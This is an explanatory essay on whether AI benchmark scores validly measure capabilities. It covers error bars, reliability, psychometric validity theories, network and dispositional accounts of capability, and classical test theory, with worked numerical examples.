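# Construct validity of AI capability evaluations, and whether more precise measurement reduces uncertainty about what is measured

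## What does an AI capability evaluation measure?

An AI capability evaluation tests how well an AI system can do some kind of task. An evaluator gives the system a set of items, records its responses, scores them by a fixed rule and usually reports one number. A benchmark is a reusable set of items with a scoring rule, so that different groups can run the same test on different systems. Most current benchmarks are for large language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text. The tasks range from school arithmetic to finding security flaws in software. Developers use benchmarks to compare versions of a model, customers use them to compare products, and companies and governments consult them when judging whether a model could help somebody do serious harm.

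For nearly all of these purposes, a score matters because people take it as evidence of something broader than performance on the test items. For example, they may take a score on a few hundred word problems as evidence of an ability to reason about quantities. The Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2026) therefore treats evaluation as inference, in which the evaluator uses a model's responses to estimate a property that can't be observed directly.

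### From answers to a claim

Suppose a mathematics benchmark consists of short word problems, each with a single number as its answer. Testing a model on it leads to a statement about the model's abilities in four steps. First, the model produces a text answer to each problem. Second, a script marks each answer 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 otherwise, then averages the marks to get a score, say 0.80. Third, the evaluator treats the score as an estimate of how the model would do on other problems of the same sort. Fourth, someone writes that the model is good at mathematical reasoning.

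Psychologists call the property in the last step a construct, meaning something that testers want to measure but cannot observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to the capabilities of language models and contrasts them with a person's height, which can be measured directly. Calling a property a construct does not establish that it exists. "Mathematical reasoning" might refer to one thing in the model, several loosely connected things, or nothing in the model at all.

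The operationalisation of a construct is the set of concrete tasks, marking rule and test conditions that stand in for it in practice. GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school maths word problems, is a real example. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmark articles, distinguishes the benchmark's phenomenon, task and metric. The phenomenon (the paper's word for the construct) is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. The test conditions include the harness, which is the software around the model during the test, including prompts, tools, memory, and limits on time or cost. A model may well score differently with a calculator than without one, so "the model scores 80%" strictly describes a model and a harness together.

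### How much the number of items matters

Generalizing from a benchmark score to similar items involves sampling uncertainty, which statisticians know how to handle. The benchmark contains only some of the items it could have contained, and the model, whose output is partly random, gave only some of the answers it could have given. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, addresses this uncertainty by treating the items as a random draw from an infinite, unseen "super-population" and estimating how far the average score on the drawn items is likely to be from the average over the whole super-population.

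If each item is marked right or wrong and the score is p on n independent items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score; over many repetitions, about 95% of intervals built this way contain the population average. At 80% on 100 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 72% to 88%. At 80% on 10,000 items, the standard error is 0.4 points and the interval is a tenth as wide, from 79.2% to 80.8%. Real benchmarks fall roughly within this range of sizes. Among those that Miller discusses, HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, has 164 items, MATH has 5,000, and DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has 9,622.

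The narrower bar is worth having. Suppose a second model scores 82%. On 100 items the gap of 2 points has a standard error of about 5.5 points, if one treats the two scores as independent, and luck explains it easily. On 10,000 items the standard error of the gap is about 0.55 points and luck becomes a poor explanation. (Miller recommends comparing the two models item by item, which usually narrows the bar further, because models tend to agree on which items are hard.)

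The formula assumes that items are drawn independently, but often they are not. MGSM, a multilingual test, consists of 250 problems in ten versions each, and DROP asks many questions about each passage. When Miller corrected for this grouping in results from real models, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM and roughly tripled on DROP. In the extreme case, if 10,000 items were 100 problems worded 100 ways each, and a model solved either every version of a problem or none, they would carry no more information than 100 items, and the error bar would be back at 4 points.

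### Two things that 80% can mean

Evaluators who report an error bar do not always say which quantity it describes. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes two. Benchmark accuracy is the share of correct answers a model gives on a fixed set of items, and generalized accuracy is the share it would give across all the potential items that resemble them. Uncertainty about benchmark accuracy concerns whether a model that scored 80% would do so again on the same test, whereas uncertainty about generalized accuracy concerns how it would perform on items that have not been asked.

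The two come apart because marks vary for two reasons. Some items are harder for the model than others, and the model does not always give the same answer to the same item. Miller writes the variance of the average score as (Var(x) + E[σ²])/n. Here x is the model's chance of getting an item right, Var(x) measures how much that chance differs between items, and E[σ²] is the average variance from one run to the next within an item. With a fixed set of items only E[σ²] matters. With a sample of items both terms do. For a model at 80% they add up to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and if they happen to be equal, at 0.08 each, three test designs give these standard errors:

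| Test design | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items, one answer each | 2.8 points | 4.0 points |
| 100 items, eight answers each | 1.0 point | 3.0 points |
| 10,000 independent items, one answer each | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |

Repeatedly asking a model the same hundred items can measure its score on those items as precisely as one likes. But the standard error of its estimated score on similar items never falls below 2.8 points, because repetition adds no new items.

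The distinction affects which model comes out ahead. NIST's *New Report*, its February 2026 announcement of the report, uses GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, to show that the ordinary error bar (the standard deviation of the marks divided by √n) is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may differ significantly on the questions in the set but not on the wider population of questions.

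Two tasks can also have the same average accuracy but different mixtures of the two kinds of variation. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks from another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. One task has word problems about small tables, and the other has arguments to classify as logically valid or invalid. Compared with the logic task, the models were more consistent on any single table problem, but their performance varied more from one table problem to another. Keller and colleagues separate the two kinds of variation with generalized linear mixed models, regressions that estimate each question's difficulty and each system's ability. On 22 AI models and three benchmarks, this method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than plain averaging, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

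The super-population is hypothetical, and all we know about it is that its items would be similar to those in the benchmark. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict its performance on larger numbers, which language models struggle with. Adding another 9,900 problems in the same style would greatly narrow the interval around the model's success rate, but only for problems with easy arithmetic.

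### Precision, reliability, accuracy, validity

Metrologists, who study physical measurement, and psychologists each have a pair of terms for these matters, and the pairs only partly match. The metrologists' definitions come from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the field's international vocabulary. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.15 measurement precision* defines precision as how closely repeated measurements of the same or similar objects agree under stated conditions, and notes that people sometimes say "precision" when they mean accuracy. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.13 measurement accuracy* defines accuracy as how close a measured value is to the true value of the measurand, the quantity the measurement is meant to determine. An evaluation with mistakes in its answer key can be very precise but still inaccurate, because the mistakes distort the score in the same way on every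 run.

Psychologists' counterpart to precision is reliability, the share of the variation in scores between test-takers that is not random error. Unlike precision, it depends on who takes the test. If the true scores of a group of models have a standard deviation of 10 points and the test has a standard error of 4 points, the reliability is 100/(100 + 16), or 0.86. For a group of closely matched models, with a standard deviation of only 2 points, the same test has a reliability of 4/(4 + 16), or 0.20. Reducing the standard error to 0.4 points would raise the reliability for this second group to 0.96.

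Validity is the counterpart to accuracy, though the match is looser. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which the American Educational Research Association publishes with two other professional bodies, define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. On this definition, validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores, not to the test itself. A model's score of 80% might be good support for using it to check homework but poor support for the claim that it can reason mathematically. Construct validity is the support for interpreting a score as a measure of the intended construct, though theorists disagree about what that support has to consist of. Accuracy presupposes a measurand with a true value. If the measurand is the share of these items that the model gets right, the score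 can be highly accurate even if it is a mistake to interpret it as a measure of mathematical reasoning.

Measures of precision and reliability do not detect errors that repeat. When a second language model marks essays or other open-ended answers, it may favour whichever answer it sees first, and Truong and Koyejo note that such a bias can be perfectly reliable. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses a statistical model that splits each score into parts due to the tested system, the item, the judge and their combinations. One part is a judge's leniency or harshness towards a particular system across all items. Adding items averages out other parts of the error but does not reduce this one; only adding judges does. A script that compares numbers avoids this problem but has others.

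### What the performance shows

If a model scores 80% on 10,000 independent items, with no flaws in the sampling, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points. At least three quite different models could produce that result. One works through the problems and makes mistakes on the longer ones. Another saw most of the problems, or close variants, in its training data and reproduces the answers. A third solves nearly all of them but gives a fifth of its answers in a format that the scoring script does not recognise. The standard error is the same for all three because its formula uses only the score and the number of items.

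Psychologists divide such failures into two kinds. Construct underrepresentation is a test's failure to cover relevant parts of the construct, as when every problem has convenient numbers or a test of mathematical reasoning never asks for a proof. Construct-irrelevant variance is differences in scores caused by something other than the construct. For example, familiarity with the items raises a score, and trouble with the answer format lowers it. Bean and colleagues point out that strict output formats can themselves be hard for models, and that tests of commonsense reasoning can't easily separate reasoning from prior knowledge. Adding more items from the same source repeats the same omissions and the same irrelevant influences on scores.

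Whether a skill is irrelevant to an evaluation depends on how the construct is defined. Some definitions of mathematical reasoning include long multiplication, while others treat it as irrelevant. If a model sets up every problem correctly but makes arithmetic mistakes, an evaluator who has not specified a definition cannot tell whether its score is too low.

The last step leaves open which property the score reflects, how strongly it does so, and whether the model has such a property at all. This can be called construct uncertainty, though the term is not established. Statistical papers tend to cover it only briefly. Miller says he is agnostic about the merits of the evaluations whose error bars he computes, yet he also presents the super-population as a route to the underlying skill, and NIST describes its regressions as estimating latent capabilities. Both descriptions implicitly include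 the fourth step along with the third. The formulas give either an average over a population of items or the number that best accounts for a pattern of right and wrong answers. Whether that quantity measures a skill is a further question, and Truong and Koyejo argue that response data alone cannot answer it, because substantively different underlying structures can produce the same responses.

Better measurement may still help show what a test measures. NIST estimated how hard each GPQA-Diamond question was for the 22 models, and the estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. Different questions may be hard for models and for people, or the labels may have been poor. Either way, the estimates for individual questions gave a clue about what the test measures, which the average score could not have given.

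A more precise score can refine an answer within the evaluators' assumptions without reducing doubt about what the system is. For the model that scored 80%, the assumptions are that the items represent mathematical reasoning, that the scores depend on it and little else, and that a model can have more or less of it. Going from 100 items to 10,000 of the same kind tests none of these assumptions. It is less clear whether other kinds of precision, about single items or about the conditions under which scores change, could test them.

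## What must hold for a score to measure a capability?

Whether any kind of precision can test such assumptions depends on what it takes for a score to measure something. Psychologists have argued about this since the 1950s and have produced three main accounts. Suppose the model that scores 80% on grade-school word problems were tested on unlimited problems of the same kind, with unlimited runs, so that its score was known to be exactly 80%. The accounts differ over what could still be wrong with calling this score a measurement of mathematical reasoning.

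### Meaning from a network of laws

An employer who gives job applicants an aptitude test can check the scores against how well people later do the job. A psychologist who writes a test of anxiety can't make a similar check, because no other measure of anxiety is good enough to serve as the standard. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) addressed this problem in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They proposed that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs, and they called the interlocking system of laws a nomological network. The laws may connect observable quantities with each other, constructs with observable quantities, or constructs with each other. They may be statistical, and many steps of reasoning may separate a construct from anything a researcher can observe, but at least some of the laws must involve something observable. Researchers learn more about a construct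 by adding laws to the network or by making the existing ones more definite.

Their main example is an imaginary test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together along a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) Using the test to predict sweating requires no interpretation of the scores. But if somebody claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. Other correlations help to decide between these interpretations. Scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is, 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Psychologists call this convergent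 evidence because the scores correlate with measures they should correlate with if the test measures anxiety. There is also discriminant evidence, meaning that the scores don't correlate with things they shouldn't if the test measures anxiety. They have almost no correlation with social class, vocational aims or values, although a test of ambition should correlate with these.

Testing ten thousand more students would make the 0.50 correlation more precise but would not help determine whether the test measures anxiety or ambition. The ratings and the electric shocks do help, because they are so unlike the exam. Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to successful predictions about very different things than to predictions about similar ones. In another of their examples, a psychologist finds that scores on vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities are correlated, and concludes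 that intelligence is skill with words. Then scores on a puzzle with coloured blocks, which the tester explains in mime, turn out to correlate with the others. This result undermines the psychologist's interpretation, which adding more vocabulary items would not have done.

Sometimes the network allows a rough estimate of how much of a score reflects the construct. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose psychologists define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in its scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success at a practical puzzle that takes some creativity, a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity is 0.60² = 36%. That share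 therefore seems to lie between 36% and 84%. This 48-point range would remain even if both correlations were known exactly, and narrowing it would take further studies with other measures.

For the model with an exact score of 80%, the remaining doubt is about the network. Someone has to specify what should and should not be associated with mathematical reasoning, then check whether the scores fit. People who specify different networks may interpret the same findings in opposite ways. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" to mean overt assault and another who includes repressed hostility. The same evidence convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not. Two evaluators who disagree about whether long multiplication is part of mathematical reasoning would be in the same position.

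Experiments can also help show what a test measures. If coaching improves pupils' test scores but not their school work, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. An evaluator could likewise train a model on practice problems and see whether the model also improves at mathematics outside the test's format.

### Support for an interpretation

Cronbach and Meehl remarked that one validates a principle for making inferences rather than a test. Samuel Messick (1989) and later Michael Kane built their theories on this idea. According to *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026), they ask whether evidence and background assumptions justify the inferences people draw from a score, and Messick also considers the ethical consequences of using it. Neither needs to settle whether the score reflects a real attribute.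 The definition in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* takes the same approach.

A school that wants to use the model to check homework needs reasons to think that the homework resembles the test problems, that the model will run with the same software around it, and that the one answer in five that is wrong will not do pupils much harm. An exact score settles how well the model does on other problems of the same kind as those in the test, but it doesn't support any of these three assumptions. A trial on real homework would reduce the school's doubt more than an exact score does.

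Critics object that this account is too broad. Freiesleben argues that if validity depends on assumptions, uses and consequences together, it is hard to say where anyone establishes it. He also thinks the account offers little help in working out what "reasoning" means. He points out that Kane himself says inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network. The school can probably do without one, because its claim is about homework and it can test that claim on homework. Someone who claims that the model reasons mathematically has no such direct check and faces the problem that Cronbach and Meehl set out to solve.

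### A cause behind the scores

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argued in *The Concept of Validity* that validity theory had become too complicated and had lost sight of what tests are for. They proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and if variations in it cause variations in the outcomes of the measurement. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions because temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury expand or contract. In a school with pupils of many ages, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase as children grow. But differences in reading ability don't cause differences in shoe size, so shoe size doesn't measure reading ability, however precisely it is determined.

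The same three psychologists give a shorter definition in *Validity and Truth*: a test is valid for an attribute if and only if it is true that its scores measure the attribute. What "measure" means depends on which theory of measurement one adopts. This definition makes validity a matter of fact, independent of what anybody knows about it. A test could be valid even if nobody had gathered any evidence, or invalid despite an impressive set of correlations. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, describes the disagreement with Messick as one about whether validity belongs to the measuring instrument, as Borsboom and his co-authors hold, or to the inferences from scores, as Messick holds.

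On the causal account, an exact score of 80% on a test of mathematical reasoning leaves two doubts. Language models may have no such attribute as mathematical reasoning. Or they may have it, but differences in their scores may come from something else, such as how many of the test problems were in each developer's training data. In that case, a more precise score would measure exposure to the test more precisely. The most helpful evidence would come from changing the attribute, keeping everything else fixed, and checking whether the score changes. Researchers can do this more easily with models than with people because they can alter a model's internal components and rerun the test, but they first have to know which components to alter.

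In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that the usual statistical models of test scores make consistent sense only if the unobserved variables in them are real, and that these variables can be treated as causes. But in models of how people differ, the causal relation does not carry over to the individual person. Similarly, even if differences in one attribute explain why some language models outscore others, that attribute may not explain how any one of them arrives at an answer. To establish that, researchers would have to describe the processes inside the individual model.

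### Freiesleben's network for reasoning

Freiesleben, a philosopher at LMU Munich, argues that researchers who study language models should adopt the network account. He objects that the causal account leaves unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal components produce its behaviour, might provide an answer, but he says researchers have so far mainly identified mechanisms for narrow things such as facts about Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition.

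Freiesleben considers two replies a defender of the causal account could make. The first is to accept that benchmarks do not measure capabilities in language models at all. He finds this too restrictive, because capability terms help people describe and predict what models do, whether or not the terms refer to something inside the models. A defender could agree that the terms are useful and still deny that benchmarks measure capabilities. The second reply is to identify a capability with the corresponding behaviour. But a model's behaviour on one kind of task does not generally cause its behaviour on another, and without causes, capabilities are theorised in much the same way under the causal account as under a network account.

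Freiesleben's procedure has four steps, which he illustrates using reasoning as the example capability. The researcher starts with the network before writing any test. Freiesleben borrows one from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a general factor at the top. In this theory, reasoning is a weighted combination of tasks, including continuing sequences, solving syllogisms and planning. People who reason well should also tend to have good working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Emotional intelligence should be unrelated to reasoning.

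In the second step the researcher designs a benchmark for each task and validates it separately. For sequence continuation, an item might be 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, ? (the answer is 21) or a sequence of days of the week. The items should represent the task and should not have been in the models' training data. Two sequence continuation benchmarks by independent teams should give similar results. Scores used to choose a model for filling in tax forms should predict how well models fill them in.

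In the third step, the researcher combines the task scores into a reasoning score for every model on a leaderboard, does the same for working memory and emotional intelligence, and compares the correlations between these scores with those in the network. In the fourth step, the researcher resolves any conflict by revising the benchmarks or the network and repeating the process. If there is no conflict, the benchmark measures reasoning relative to that network.

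The third step introduces sampling uncertainty that testing each model more thoroughly cannot remove, because the correlations are calculated across models. If reasoning and working memory correlate at 0.60 across ten models, the standard formula gives a 95% interval for the correlation from about −0.05 to 0.89, even if every score is exact. With a hundred models, the interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.71. The formula also assumes that the models are independent, but many share training data or descend from one another.

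The causal theorists mainly object that correlations, however strong, do not show that a word refers to anything. They add that few psychological terms belong to a network definite enough to pick out one thing. Freiesleben replies that psychologists have had to work with thin networks because it is hard to give the same people many tests, whereas a language model can be run on any number of benchmarks. He also argues that if a causal structure lies behind the scores, it will produce systematic correlations, so agreement with the network is at least necessary. If there is no such structure, agreement still partly justifies using the vocabulary of human psychology.

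The first reply seems right but incomplete, because a richer network is still a network of correlations. If the developers who train their models on the most reasoning puzzles also train them on the most memory tasks, the two sets of scores would correlate across models, as the theory predicts, because of those training choices. More benchmarks would help only if some separated the effects of training on similar tasks from the effects of reasoning.

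A second difficulty is that Freiesleben borrows a theory about people. He accepts that reasoning in language models may relate to other capabilities differently. He starts from the human theory because readers will understand "reasoning" in the human sense, even if a technical paper uses the word differently, and will expect a model that reasons well to have the abilities that usually accompany reasoning in people. Some studies already suggest that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which the human theory would not predict.

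Cronbach and Meehl list three possible explanations for a failed prediction like that one: the test does not measure the construct, the network is wrong, or the study was badly designed. A failed prediction counts against a whole set of assumptions without showing which of them is false, which philosophers call the Duhem–Quine problem. Exact scores would rule out an unlucky sample of items as an explanation, but they would not show which of the other three is correct. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because machine-learning researchers are only beginning to develop ways to validate them.

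Revising the network, unlike revising the benchmark, changes the meaning of the construct. A researcher who keeps the benchmark but drops the link with working memory is making a different claim about "reasoning". Cronbach and Meehl allow such revisions provided the researcher tests the new network on fresh data. Even then, they write, a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated".

### What a model would do if it tried

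All of this concerns how a test relates to a construct, and it leaves open what it means for a model to have a capability. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, draw on philosophical work on human abilities to answer that question. On their view, roughly, a model can do something if "trying" to do it would reliably succeed.

Harding and Sharadin start from a simpler definition, which they think most machine learning researchers assume. On this definition, a model can do a task if there are some conditions in which it reliably succeeds. Success is required only in some conditions because a model can have an ability and still fail to show it. An expert on Chinese porcelain may fail to spot a forged Ming vase in bad light, and a model may fail with one prompt but succeed with another that tells it to write out its working. Harding and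 Sharadin treat prompts and sampling settings as part of the conditions. They identify the model itself with the mathematical function at its core, which takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score to each possible next token.

A model can succeed reliably by coincidence, which is a problem for this definition. The porcelain expert might have memorised which vases in the collection are fake, or might be picking out the vases in the worst condition, which happen to be the fakes. Similarly, BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one statement follows from others, but researchers found that three simple rules could largely explain its success. One rule was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When the researchers wrote examples for which the rules gave the wrong answer, BERT did worse.

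Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. A model is able to do a task if, under some conditions, its output is reliably correct across items when that output is best explained as directed at the task. They use "trying" as a label for being directed at the task, without assuming that the model has a will. To test for trying, they propose that the evaluator make two kinds of change to the input. If the question is 23 + 34, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not.

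If a prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer, but it would give the same answer to 24 + 34. If the prompt instead asks for a random number between 50 and 60, the model may output 57, but it will probably output something else after a harmless rewording. The evaluator discards outputs that stay the same when the correct answer changes, or that change when the prompt is harmlessly reworded, and calculates the success rate on the rest.

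This procedure can separate models that have the same score. For example, two models might each answer 800 of 1,000 problems correctly. The first refuses 180 problems and gets 800 of the 820 it attempts right, a success rate of 98% on its attempts. The second attempts only 200 and gets 100 right, a success rate of 50%. It answers the other 800 from memory, 700 of them correctly.

On this account, even an exact score leaves open whether the model was attempting the task and whether it would do better in conditions that nobody has tried. Altering the test items reduces the first doubt, and testing a wider range of prompts and tools reduces the second. Reliable success in one set of conditions is enough to show that the model has the ability, whereas failure shows only that it did not succeed in the conditions the evaluator tried.

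Harding and Sharadin acknowledge limits to their behavioural test. No such test can distinguish two capabilities that would lead to the same behaviour in every condition. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input changes the task. Behaviour also never shows which explanation of it is best, so researchers may have to look inside the model. They advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of items, as the second model in the example does. An evaluator also has to know what the task is to say which changes are relevant to it, which is easy for addition but for mathematical reasoning raises the disagreement over long multiplication again.

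### Success as a function of demands

Abilities also come in degrees. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, compare a capability to fragility. A wine glass is fragile because it would break if somebody struck it hard enough, even if nobody ever does, and the force needed to break it measures how fragile it is. Philosophers call such properties dispositions. To measure a model's mathematical capability, in this view, is to find out how its chance of success changes as problems become more demanding. Voudouris and colleagues write this as p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v, such as a correct answer, given the relevant features π of the problem and its context and the relevant properties θ of the system. (They distinguish capabilities from propensities, such as a tendency to deceive, which vary with the incentives in a situation rather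 than with the demands of a task.)

They do not think that average scores measure capabilities, and they use an analogy to explain why. Someone with no theory of heat dips eight indicators into a cup of tea, including marked tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and a hand. Five of the eight respond; for example, a liquid passes its mark and the chocolate melts. The experimenter reports that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. This number rises with temperature, but it depends on which indicators were used, and it gives no basis for judging anything hotter or colder than they can register. Repeating the test a thousand times with the same eight indicators would make the number very precise without fixing either problem.

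A small example shows what an average can hide. Two models take a test with equal numbers of problems that need two, four, six, eight and ten steps of arithmetic:

| Steps needed | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Model B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Model A would score 0% and Model B 80% on a test of only ten-step problems. Model A would score 100% on a test with no ten-step problems. The average score alone does not show how much the results depend on the share of ten-step problems.

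Voudouris and colleagues propose four steps for measuring a capability. First, the evaluator specifies whether the system under test is the bare model or the model in its harness, because the two can differ in capability, just as a glass in a padded box breaks less easily than the glass alone. Second, the evaluator hypothesizes which features of a task make it hard. In arithmetic, these might be the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. Third, the evaluator measures those features without looking at how any model performs. If "hard" just meant "what models get wrong", difficulty could not explain why models fail. Fourth, the evaluator varies the features while keeping the system fixed and records how the success rate changes.

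Even if all the percentages in the table were exact, the hypothesis would still be in doubt. Ten-step problems usually take more words to state than two-step problems, and Model A may have trouble with the length of the text. The evaluator could test this by adding irrelevant detail to the two-step problems and writing the ten-step problems as briefly as possible. Voudouris and colleagues admit that nobody has a mature theory of which features matter for AI systems. They compare this to early work on thermometers, when researchers made progress despite false theories of heat because they had made their assumptions explicit.

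They also hope that such curves will support predictions outside the range that evaluators can test, including tasks too dangerous to try. Those predictions must rest on an understanding of why success declines. An evaluator who had tested Model A only on problems with up to eight steps would have had no reason to expect it to fail every problem with ten.

### Does the capability have to exist?

If capabilities are dispositions, the causal theorists' requirement may seem easy to meet. Voudouris and colleagues require a causal basis, meaning properties of the system that, together with the task, cause its behaviour. They don't require an evaluator to know how those properties cause it. Any model that answers questions has parameters that cause its answers, so in this weak sense its score always has a causal basis.

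Arithmetic ability may not be a single thing that models have more or less of. Suppose evaluators measure how well several models cope with more steps, longer numbers and more carrying. If the same models do best on all three, it makes sense to speak of a single ability that they have to different degrees. If one model copes well with many steps but badly with long numbers, and another does the reverse, which of them is better at arithmetic depends on how much somebody decides each demand should count. Voudouris and colleagues allow for this by letting θ be a list of very specific capabilities, one for each demand. Each capability on the list might then meet the conditions of Borsboom and colleagues even if "arithmetic ability" did not. More precise curves would show whether the demands rank the models differently or whether the apparent differences are noise.

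How much it matters whether a single ability exists depends on the claim. If the model performs well on a fair sample of the school's homework, the school need not care whether one ability or twenty produced the answers. But people use words like "reasoning" because they expect success on a test to carry over to tasks that are not on it. Freiesleben makes a good case that starting with a network is more practical, since researchers can check correlations now but cannot yet say what reasoning inside a model would be. The cause of those correlations matters when somebody relies on them to judge a new model. If performance on word problems and proof-writing was correlated in past models only because developers trained for both, a model trained for word problems alone could get an excellent score and be unable to write a proof.

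## Does a more reliable test measure the capability better?

A score of exactly 80% is an idealisation, because real scores contain error. Evaluators add items and runs to reduce that error, and they can use classical test theory, which psychologists developed between 1904 and the 1960s, to calculate how much this helps. A more reliable test usually does measure a capability better, but the improvement soon levels off. Choosing items that are too alike can even raise reliability while making the test a worse measure of the capability.

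### What a true score is

The theory starts from one equation:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average that a test-taker would get over endless independent repetitions of the same test under the same conditions. The error is the score on one occasion minus that average. These are definitions, so no data could contradict the equation "observed score = true score + error".

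With people, the repetitions have to be imaginary, because people remember their answers, learn and get tired. Traub (1997), in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, regards Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick's 1968 book as the culmination of the theory. The book borrows a thought experiment in which somebody asks a Mr Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, washes his brain, and asks again. An evaluator can do almost this with a language model by starting every run from the same state, with no memory of the last one. So the budget is the main limit on how closely an evaluator can estimate a model's true score on a fixed test.

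The word "true" is misleading, though. A true score is defined by a test, not a construct, so every scoring rule has one, even an arbitrary rule. Someone could mark ten word problems, add the number of commas in the answers, and double the total for models whose names begin with G. The result would have a true score and would probably be very reliable. Even on a valid test, the true score can differ from the construct. For example, a medical test might detect a disease in 80% of the people who have it and miss the rest purely by chance. A patient with the disease would then have a true score of 0.8, which is the chance of testing positive and not the amount of disease.

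*Position* (2025), which urges evaluators to base their tests on an explicit theory of capability, argues that virtually all widely used benchmarks already assume the classical model and treat average performance on the questions as the capability itself. On that assumption, a more reliable score is by definition a better measure of the capability. But if an evaluator uses "mathematical reasoning" to mean more than average performance on the questions, it is an open question how closely the true score correlates with the capability.

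### The ceiling

In classical test theory, reliability is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores. It limits how strongly a test can correlate with anything else, including success on real homework, scores on another benchmark, and the construct itself.

Let X be the observed score, T the true score, ρ the reliability and Y the other quantity. If the errors have nothing to do with Y, all of the covariance between X and Y comes from T. To turn a covariance into a correlation, one divides by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of X is larger than that of T by a factor of 1/√ρ. Therefore:

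correlation(X, Y) = correlation(T, Y) × √ρ

The correlation between a test's scores and the capability it is meant to measure cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on the use of language models in psychology, gives the example of a personality inventory with a reliability of 0.40. Its scores cannot correlate above √0.40, or about 0.63, with anything else, even something measured without error. The paper also warns that many measurements of language models fall well below the usual standards of reliability under realistic conditions. In those cases, making the test more reliable is a sensible first step. But greater reliability only raises the upper limit on the correlation, and the scores of a perfectly reliable test could still have any correlation with the capability, including zero.

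### Correcting for error

Error in either of two measures weakens ("attenuates") the correlation between them. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for attenuation, which estimates what the correlation would be without error. The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If two tests with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 correlate at 0.38, the corrected correlation is 0.38/√(0.5 × 0.8), or 0.60.

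Spearman (1910) explained that a correlation has little scientific value if it depends as much on how efficiently two things were measured as on the things themselves. Testing more people doesn't solve this, as *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* notes. With more test-takers, the observed correlation becomes more stable, but measurement error still weakens it. Adding more models to a leaderboard would have the same effect.

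The correction angered the statistician Karl Pearson. He had found that brothers correlate about 0.5 on mental as well as physical characteristics, and Spearman had "corrected" the figure for mental ability to 0.8. Pearson objected that the formula could give correlations above 1, which are impossible. As Traub relates, Spearman replied that sampling error could cause this and recommended setting such values to 1. Researchers still do so. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares correlations between questionnaire scales in people and in language models, caps corrected values at 1. Its reliabilities, estimated from 272 Taiwanese participants, were as low as 0.30, for a two-item scale of agreeableness. Correcting for a reliability of 0.30 multiplies every correlation with that scale by 1.8, before any correction for the other measure.

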